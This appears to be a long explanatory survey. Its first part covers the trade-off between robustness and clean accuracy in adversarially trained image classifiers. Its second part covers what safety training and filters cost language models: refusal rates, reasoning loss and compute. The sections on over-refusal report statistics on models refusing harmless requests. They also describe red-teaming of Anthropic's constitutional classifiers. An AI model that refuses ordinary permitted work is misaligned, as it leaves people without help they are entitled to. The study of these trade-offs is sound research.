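Some classes have no gap between them. A result from October 2026 addresses this case. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, start from the Bayes classifier, which picks the likelier class at every point and so has the highest clean accuracy possible. They compare it with the classifier that has the highest robust accuracy for a given ε, and ask how far apart the two decision regions can be. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that

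- the distance is at most C√ε if the Bayes boundary can have sharp corners
- the distance is at most Cε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

where C depends on the data but not on ε. Cutting ε to a quarter would halve the first limit and quarter the second.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the optimal robust classifier's region for one class extends far into an area where the other class is more likely. Removing a ball from the region at its farthest point would correct many labels there and expose relatively few other inputs to attack. This would improve robust accuracy, which contradicts the assumption that the classifier was optimal. The region can therefore extend only a short distance into that area.

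The result applies to problems with two classes and to classifiers of any shape. It assumes that inputs can occur everywhere, with no empty gap between the classes, and that one class becomes steadily more likely with distance from the boundary. It complements the separation theorem, which requires a gap.

The result limits the distance between the two boundaries, but the loss of clean accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie between them and how lopsided the classes are there. C can also be large, and in the smooth case it typically grows in proportion to the number of input values.

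Morris and colleagues describe the Tsipras result as one about linear classifiers, though the theorem covers all classifiers. The two results are still compatible because the reliable feature in the Tsipras distribution takes only two values, while the new theorem requires probabilities that vary continuously over the input space. The Tsipras limit also applies only when ε is at least 2μ, so it doesn't cover very small attacks, where the new bound is most informative.

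Morris and colleagues extend their result to classifiers that learn from a finite sample, but their guarantee requires the number of examples to grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is now the number of input values. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.031 the guarantee requires roughly 10^7,000 photographs. The theorem gives only a sufficient number, so a learner might need far fewer, but a good robust classifier is of little use if nobody has enough data to find it.

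### Accuracy lost for want of data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that a limited training set can be enough to make adversarial training reduce accuracy, even when a perfect robust classifier exists, the model can represent it, and no attack changes the correct answer.

Surprisingly, adding correct examples to the training data can make a model worse. A simple illustration uses a linear model, a weighted sum of three input values. Suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 1), and the learner has seen one example, with input (0, 0, 1) and answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Only the first weight is wrong.

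After we add a correct example, the input (1, 1, 0) with the answer 2, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 1). The error in the first weight shrinks from 2 to 1, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on the model's future inputs. If the first two values vary independently around zero, with an average square of 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 4 to 11.

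The learner made errors because many solutions fit its training data, and its preference for small weights selected a poor one. Adversarial training can fail for the same reason. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a curve-fitting problem whose true function is a staircase. Given a few points, a standard method fits a straight line up the stairs, which is nearly right everywhere. Robust training adds points slightly to the left and right of each original point, at the same height because each step is flat. The smoothest curve through all of these points fits the steps that contain them but swings far from the staircase elsewhere. The problem disappears when there are enough points on every step.

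On this account, the accuracy loss should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Both this pattern and the seemingly opposite one that Tsipras and colleagues found earlier, in which extra images turned a benefit into a loss, can occur. Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Min and others in which the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing, provided that the attacks are too weak to change the true answer. With stronger attacks, some loss remains even with unlimited data.

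Labelled photographs are expensive, but unlabelled ones are plentiful, and a method called robust self-training makes use of them:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network to be robust on both sets.

The ordinary network is accurate on unaltered images, so training on its labels keeps the new network close to it on typical inputs. The robust part of the training keeps the new network's answers stable when an image is altered slightly. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off for the weighted-sum model, given noiseless answers and unlimited unlabelled data. The new model's error on unaltered inputs is no higher than the ordinary model's, and attacks don't increase it.

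On the real photographs in CIFAR-10, self-training with unlabelled images reduced the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training but did not eliminate it. Clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training alone. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the robust network's clean accuracy to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the image, robust training alone slightly improved clean accuracy, and self-training improved it further.

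### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

A network could also fail because it is too simple to represent the robust classifier, however much data it has. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example similar to the Tsipras distribution. Every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 100,000 features, the sum is about 2,000 in the label's direction, give or take a few hundred, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000 and reverse the classifier's answer.

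No linear classifier can resist this attack reliably, but a model can defeat it by rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding. If the attacker lowers a feature from +1 to 0.5, rounding restores it to +1 and the attack has no effect. The trade-off therefore holds for linear classifiers but not for models that can round. Rounding wouldn't protect the Tsipras classifier, because its weak features can take any value, so an altered one looks normal.

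Rounding takes little computation, but in Nakkiran's other example a robust classifier must be vastly more complex. Let z be a string of zeros and ones, and let the label be g(z), where g is a function that takes an exponentially long time to compute. The input consists of z and one more number, which equals ε if the label is 1 and zero otherwise. An ordinary classifier can use that number alone and always be right. An attacker can erase the difference with a change of size ε, so a robust classifier has to compute g. Such a classifier exists, but no fast classifier does noticeably better than guessing when under attack.

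Nakkiran's examples prove only that complexity can be the obstacle, and Nakkiran doesn't suggest that classifying photographs requires functions this hard. The idea has some practical support, since Madry and colleagues found that larger networks became more robust, up to a point. Raghunathan and colleagues object that modern networks are hardly too simple, since they can memorise even random labels. But this objection covers only memorising an answer at each training image, which is easier than getting the answer right throughout the region around it.

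In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a more specific way robustness could use up a network's capacity. Superposition means a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap, so each active feature slightly disturbs the others. Normal images activate few features at once, so the disturbances stay small. An attacker can slightly activate many features chosen so that their disturbances add up in the same place.

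Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the number of features they represented. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. If large networks behave the same way, a robust network has room for fewer features than an ordinary one of the same size, which would explain its lower accuracy. Making the robust network bigger should then recover some of the lost accuracy.

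The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because nobody can count its features exactly. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a network's internal activity using a small number of features at a time. The approximation was more accurate for robust networks, as one would expect if they had less superposition. They did not measure how much the lost features had contributed to accuracy.

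### What more data or a larger network would change

These accounts make different predictions about how to get the lost accuracy back.

| Source of the loss | Would unlimited data remove it? | Would a larger network remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The best evidence is fragile (Tsipras and colleagues) | No | No |
| Attacks change the true label (Zhang and colleagues' stripes) | No | No |
| The training set leaves too much open (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Yes | Not by itself |
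| The model is too simple (Nakkiran) | No | Yes |
| Robustness leaves room for fewer features (Gorton and Lewis) | Not by itself | Probably, at least in part |

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same network. In training runs by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images and about 93% of attacked training images. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore complex enough to be robust around nearly every image it had seen, and it failed mainly on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

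The training method matters as well as the amount of data. Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorised detail. On the house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so adding dropout to the TRADES network closed roughly half of the gap in clean accuracy without any new images.

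None of this rules out an unavoidable loss. A large enough network could also memorise a sample from the Tsipras distribution robustly, because its points are so far apart, and would then fail on new inputs in the same way. A better test is whether the loss keeps shrinking as data and methods improve. In the self-training experiment, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks was 7.9 points without the extra photographs and 4.6 points when both kinds of network could use them. So at least part of the original loss came from a lack of data, but the remaining 4.6 points could still come from any of the causes in the table.

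## The measured cost of robustness in image classifiers

The 4.6-point gap left after self-training came from one experiment on one collection of photographs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the same kind of gap for 186 adversarially trained models. Papers on robust training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary ("vanilla") model, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether robust training lowered it by 2 points or 10.

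The models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers can't make a defence look stronger than it is by configuring the attack badly.

Bunzel used four of the leaderboard's tests. In three, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The fourth test, also on CIFAR-10, limits the combined change across the whole image, which makes the attack weaker.

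### Which ordinary model to compare with

The table gives average results for the robust models. Each gap is how many points lower their clean accuracy is than an ordinary model's.

| Test | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
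| CIFAR-10, combined limit | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, robust models lose about 18 or about 9 points of accuracy, depending on the baseline. The larger figure compares them with the best ordinary models, which is the relevant comparison for a buyer who could install any model. But the best ordinary models also differ from robust ones in size, design and training data, so this gap includes much more than the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel excluded ordinary models that had used extra data, but the best score stayed the same on all four tests, and the labels that mark such models are not fully reliable.

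Matching architectures comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and gives the range of 3.5 to 17.5 points. Bunzel matched 184 models, but used a related architecture for 94 of them because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact one. For example, the stand-in for a 70-layer network is a 40-layer network half as wide. With exact matches only, the average gaps are 7.9 and 4.0 points on the two CIFAR-10 tests, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where every match was already exact.

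The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high because of a mistake in the baselines. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its stand-in. The stand-in would then score 95.34%, which is exactly its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A similar ordinary network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, also equals 95.34% minus a robust model's 60.86%. The 14.0-point average is therefore more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

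Bunzel reports two cases in which a robust model beat the standard model it was matched with, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the combined limit and by 0.39 on ImageNet. A third model, also on CIFAR-10, was 0.17 points ahead. The CIFAR-10 matches are approximate. The ImageNet match is exact, but Bunzel scored standard ImageNet networks using their original training recipes even where better ones exist, so the robust model may have won because it was trained with newer techniques. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a model can be made robust without reducing its performance.

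### The most robust models

Averages over all 186 models include some old and rather poor ones. One CIFAR-10 model is almost 55 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Newer models do better. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary score rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 points to just under 14.

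The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points higher. The robust accuracy figure is too high, however. A stronger attack lowers it to 73.10%, according to a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from April 2026. That puts the model second, behind one with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

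By Goodfellow's calculation, the leading robust model is worth its accuracy loss of about 6 points once attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs, assuming the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong.

MixedNUTS recovers some of the lost accuracy by combining the answers of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher and its robust accuracy less than 1 point lower, but it needs more computation to classify each image.

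AutoAttack can badly overstate the robustness of an unusual defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that gives every real class a "dummy" partner. The classifier is trained to put altered images of cats, for example, in the dummy cat class, and the system then reports them as cats. AutoAttack is designed only to move an image out of the real cat class, so it tends to push the image into the dummy class, where it is still reported as a cat. When Yu and colleagues attacked both classes at once, the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. A defence may therefore appear to avoid the trade-off only because no one has yet designed a suitable attack.

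### When an attack changes what the picture shows

The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built it while investigating how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial photographs, and fitted a formula to the results. For training images as realistic as the real ones, it is

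L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the network's loss, which combines its errors on unaltered and attacked images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but E stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so even unlimited computing power would leave about one attacked image in ten misclassified.

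Progress towards that limit would also be very slow. They estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. Their best model took a little over 10²¹, roughly a billion times fewer. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes that training methods and architectures stay as they were in 2024.

To find out why there might be a limit, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had got wrong. They classified about 64% correctly. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

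People made these mistakes partly because the attack had changed what some pictures showed. Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer matched their labels. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, often because the picture now appeared to show a different kind of animal.

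If an attack makes a horse look like something else, the test still uses "horse" as the correct label and counts a sensible answer as an error. The usual perturbation limit of 8/255 is therefore too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and a perfect score is not a reasonable goal. The problem may get worse as classifiers improve, because a robust network does not rely on many of the fragile features that fool an ordinary one, so the attack has to add visible features of another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made to fool robust networks were also better at fooling people.

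Invalid images don't explain why networks do worse than people, though. Removing them raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

The human estimate is rough. It comes from three researchers who worked on the project, and they misread some of the original images too, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The attack targeted the network, and one aimed at people might have fooled them more often. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides a little outside support. It describes a lecture audience that misread altered images in the same way as a model, but the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes.

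Invalid images may also reduce clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the attacks used in adversarial training also produce them. A network trained on a picture that now looks like a deer but is still labeled "horse" learns a wrong answer, which could account for some of the accuracy it loses.

Despite the shared mistakes, networks with high robust accuracy can evidently still differ greatly from people in how they judge images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' answers. Each of the four classifiers tested agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, but their average had to be 50% because each choice matched exactly one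 of the two classifiers. A better test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Training methods from 2026

Newer training methods have improved both clean and robust accuracy, but usually by small amounts. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that some training images lie so close to the decision boundary that a very weak attack can push them across. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the network's robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved its clean accuracy. Their method uses weaker attacks on such images and trains the network to change its outputs gradually between altered copies of the same image.

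The table compares it with RPAT, a method from 2025, on the same small network.

| Images | Clean, RPAT | Clean, new method | Robust, RPAT | Robust, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.27% | 82.76% | 50.75% | 51.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.43% | 56.92% | 27.63% | 28.08% |

Bunzel reports an ordinary accuracy of 72.92% for this network on CIFAR-100. The new method therefore recovered about half a point of clean accuracy and left a gap of 16 points.

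Larger gains in robustness can still reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. It raised one network's accuracy against a combination of attacks on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points, but modestly lowered its accuracy on unaltered images.

Progress has been faster for vision-language models, which link images with text and can classify pictures without training on the specific classes. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) introduces R-Adapt, which focuses on a model's early layers. Its versions kept a clean accuracy of 64% to 67%, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier robust methods. One version needed no additional training and had an average robust accuracy of 48.4%, about the same as an earlier method that did need it. Another version reached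 57.2%. For these models, much of the earlier loss of clean accuracy seems to have come from how researchers made them robust.

The most direct way to measure how much performance a network loses through adversarial training is to test it before and after, which avoids having to find a matching network. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) did this with a network called ViT-B in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. Before adversarial training, its robust accuracy was zero on all three image collections they used. The last column below shows Goodfellow's calculation for their results.

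| Images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after | Attack share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 41.16% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.58% | 49% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 80.94% | 58.82% | 14.92% | 60% |

Wang, Ding and Wang also tried adjusting only the 3.6% of parameters that mattered most for robustness. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy slightly, to 41.61%, but lowered clean accuracy further, to 82.55%. With the TRADES objective, the same restriction raised clean accuracy from 86.24% to 87.00% and lowered robust accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. They state that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

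These losses are larger than those of the leading models partly because the training was on a much smaller scale. Each run took about five hours on a single graphics card. The CIFAR-10 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, which had a threshold of 7% instead of 21%, used a much larger network and 300 million artificial images.

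## What robustness and safety training cost in language models

A language model takes in text and writes more text, such as an answer to a question or a command to another program. Attackers have much more freedom with text than they had in the image tests, where they had to stay within the perturbation limit ε. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon can write anything, at any length and in any language. There is also often no agreed correct response, because the same question about a virus could come from a student or from someone planning an attack.

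A fooled language model can also do more harm than a classifier that gives a wrong label, because it may give a dangerous answer or, if it can use tools, send private files to a stranger. Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the harmful answer or action, instead of robust accuracy. No single measure replaces clean accuracy, because a defence can make a model refuse harmless requests, use more computing power, reason less well or leave tasks unfinished. Researchers measure each of these effects separately.

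### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal occurs when a language model refuses a harmless request, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?", because it resembles a harmful one. A filter that screens requests typically scores each one for how harmful it looks and blocks those above a threshold. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so lowering the threshold to block more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones.

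Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its designer can choose between three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 (0.05%) |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 5,000 (0.5%) |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 50,000 (5%) |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 15 more harmful requests but blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each harmful request stopped. The middle threshold is therefore better than the high one only if missing a harmful request is more than 300 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which is plausible for requests about nerve agents but not for requests involving swearing. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one blocks more than 11,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped.

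Harmful requests are rare, so the filter blocks many harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. At the middle threshold, it blocks only one harmless request in 200, yet about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If only 10 requests in a million were harmful, moving from the high threshold to the middle one would block 3,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped.

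A model that has learned to refuse has no adjustable threshold, but its training data have a similar effect. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of safety training for a small reasoning model, a language model that writes out its thinking before it answers. They used harmful requests and harmless ones chosen to test for over-refusal.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
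|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| R1-ACT | about 49% | 78.8% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The safest models tend to refuse more, but some methods are worse than others on both safety and false refusals. STAR-1 is safer than R1-ACT and refuses fewer harmless requests. When Sun and colleagues added dangerous-looking but harmless requests to their own method's training data, false refusals fell by 25 percentage points and safety by 3. These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because few everyday questions look dangerous.

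### Safe completions

Choosing between a full answer and a refusal works badly for requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one, so at least one of its responses was probably wrong.

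Their alternative, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5, judges the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. During training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h · s

A full answer to a risky question might be very helpful but clearly unsafe, with h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so its reward might be 0.1. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, which gives a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. Explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative also counts as helpful.

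Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a clearly unsafe answer, which it could do under a fixed penalty. But multiplication doesn't rule out small violations, since a borderline answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would earn more than the overview.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one for safe completion and one for refusal. They gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with ambiguous intent and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious. Independent reviewers who compared answers to 2,000 prompts rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the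 safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the other answer more helpful in 30%.

This is good evidence that a change in training can improve safety and helpfulness together, but weaker evidence about over-refusal. Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, where a bare refusal received the lowest score and an explained refusal scored higher. It improved only slightly on clearly harmless requests. Safety also fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious, which is roughly what one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

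*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, aiming to add explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### What filters cost to run

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate examples of both kinds and trained two filters on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

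Roughly 180 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past the first version of the filters, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractical. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%.

Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of automated attacks, while Claude without filters blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and chose the one that blocked the most attacks while keeping false refusals below fixed limits. This reverses the usual constrained decision process by limiting the loss of usefulness and maximizing safety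 within that limit.

The figure of 0.38 points is imprecise because it represents only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* page notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The strongest evidence of safety comes from thousands of hours of attacks on a different version, which refused 44% of traffic, rather than on the version with the 0.38-point increase.

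Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters with one that checks the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This made the system harder to fool but used 50% more computing power. They then cut computing use to well below its original level by screening in two stages. A filter that needs little computing power checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to a better one that needs more.

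In the worked example above, the first filter could use the low threshold, which catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests. The 50,000 harmless requests it flags would get a check from a second, better filter instead of a refusal. In one of the systems Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Together, the two used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the second filter on everything.

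The first stage of the final system needs almost no extra compute because it uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal signals that Claude already computes while writing its answer.

| System | Computing cost of filters, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate filters | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
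| One filter reading both sides | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then better filter | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then better filter | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computation, which agrees with 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% (about 0.8%). Its claim that refusals fell by 87% is less convincing because it compares a 0.38% increase in refusals over an unguarded model in the 2025 sample with the 0.05% of a month's traffic that the new filters flagged. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

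The final step, adding the probe, also involved a small trade-off. It cut computation to an eighth but raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, or 14 more per 100,000 requests. Its apparent gain in robustness is uncertain because the lowest rate of weaknesses in the table is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. The systems also protected different Claude models, and newer, more efficient filter models account for some of the reduction in computation. Still, the reduction is far too large for these differences to cast doubt on it.

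### Reasoning ability lost in safety training

Changing the model itself can damage abilities unrelated to harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave that name to the drop in a model's reasoning scores caused by safety training. This drop is one part of the alignment tax, which is everything given up by building and using a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a language model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. In one version of this data, DirectRefusal, every response is a short, fixed piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In the other, taken from an existing collection called SafeChain, the model reasons at length before responding. The table gives average accuracy on three tests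 of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. Training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. The trade-off also applied in reverse, because the earlier reasoning training had made the model less safe.

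Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training. Their results for other models were more mixed. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's science test score by 8 points and didn't make the model any safer. The same data lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, although that model's safety improved less than s1.1-32B's. SafeChain's responses came from another DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training on familiar-looking text does less damage.

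Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea directly. Before safety training, they had the model rewrite the thinking and responses in the safety data in its own words. If a rewrite was rambling or included comments on the instructions, they kept the original text. Then they trained the model as usual. The smaller s1.1-7B model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training.

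| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy, so much of the damage came from their wording rather than from learning to refuse. Rewriting the STAR-1 examples recovered only a fifth. Every version still scored at least 9 points lower on reasoning than the original model. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples could train the model to refuse effectively, so 1,000 may be far more than necessary.

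Sun and colleagues changed the sequence instead. After a brief warm-up on safety examples, their method trains the model on harmful requests, harmless lookalikes and reasoning problems at the same time. At each step, the computer works out the change to the model's parameters that would most improve safety, g_s, and the one that would most improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

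g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

Suppose the model has two parameters. Reasoning improves fastest when the first increases, so g_r = (1, 0), while safety improves fastest along g_s = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, and the corrected safety change is (0, 2). It still raises the second parameter, which helps safety, but no longer lowers the first. For very small steps, the corrected change can't reduce the reasoning score used in training. Real steps are larger, so small losses can add up, and the guarantee covers only the abilities that the reasoning problems test.

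After safety training, the average safety score of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The loss was larger on one programming test, where the score fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Versions with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters improved slightly on average, and a version with 671 billion lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test. These figures may understate how much safety training reduces performance, because the models also received extra practice in reasoning. A fairer baseline would be a model that had the same practice but no safety training.

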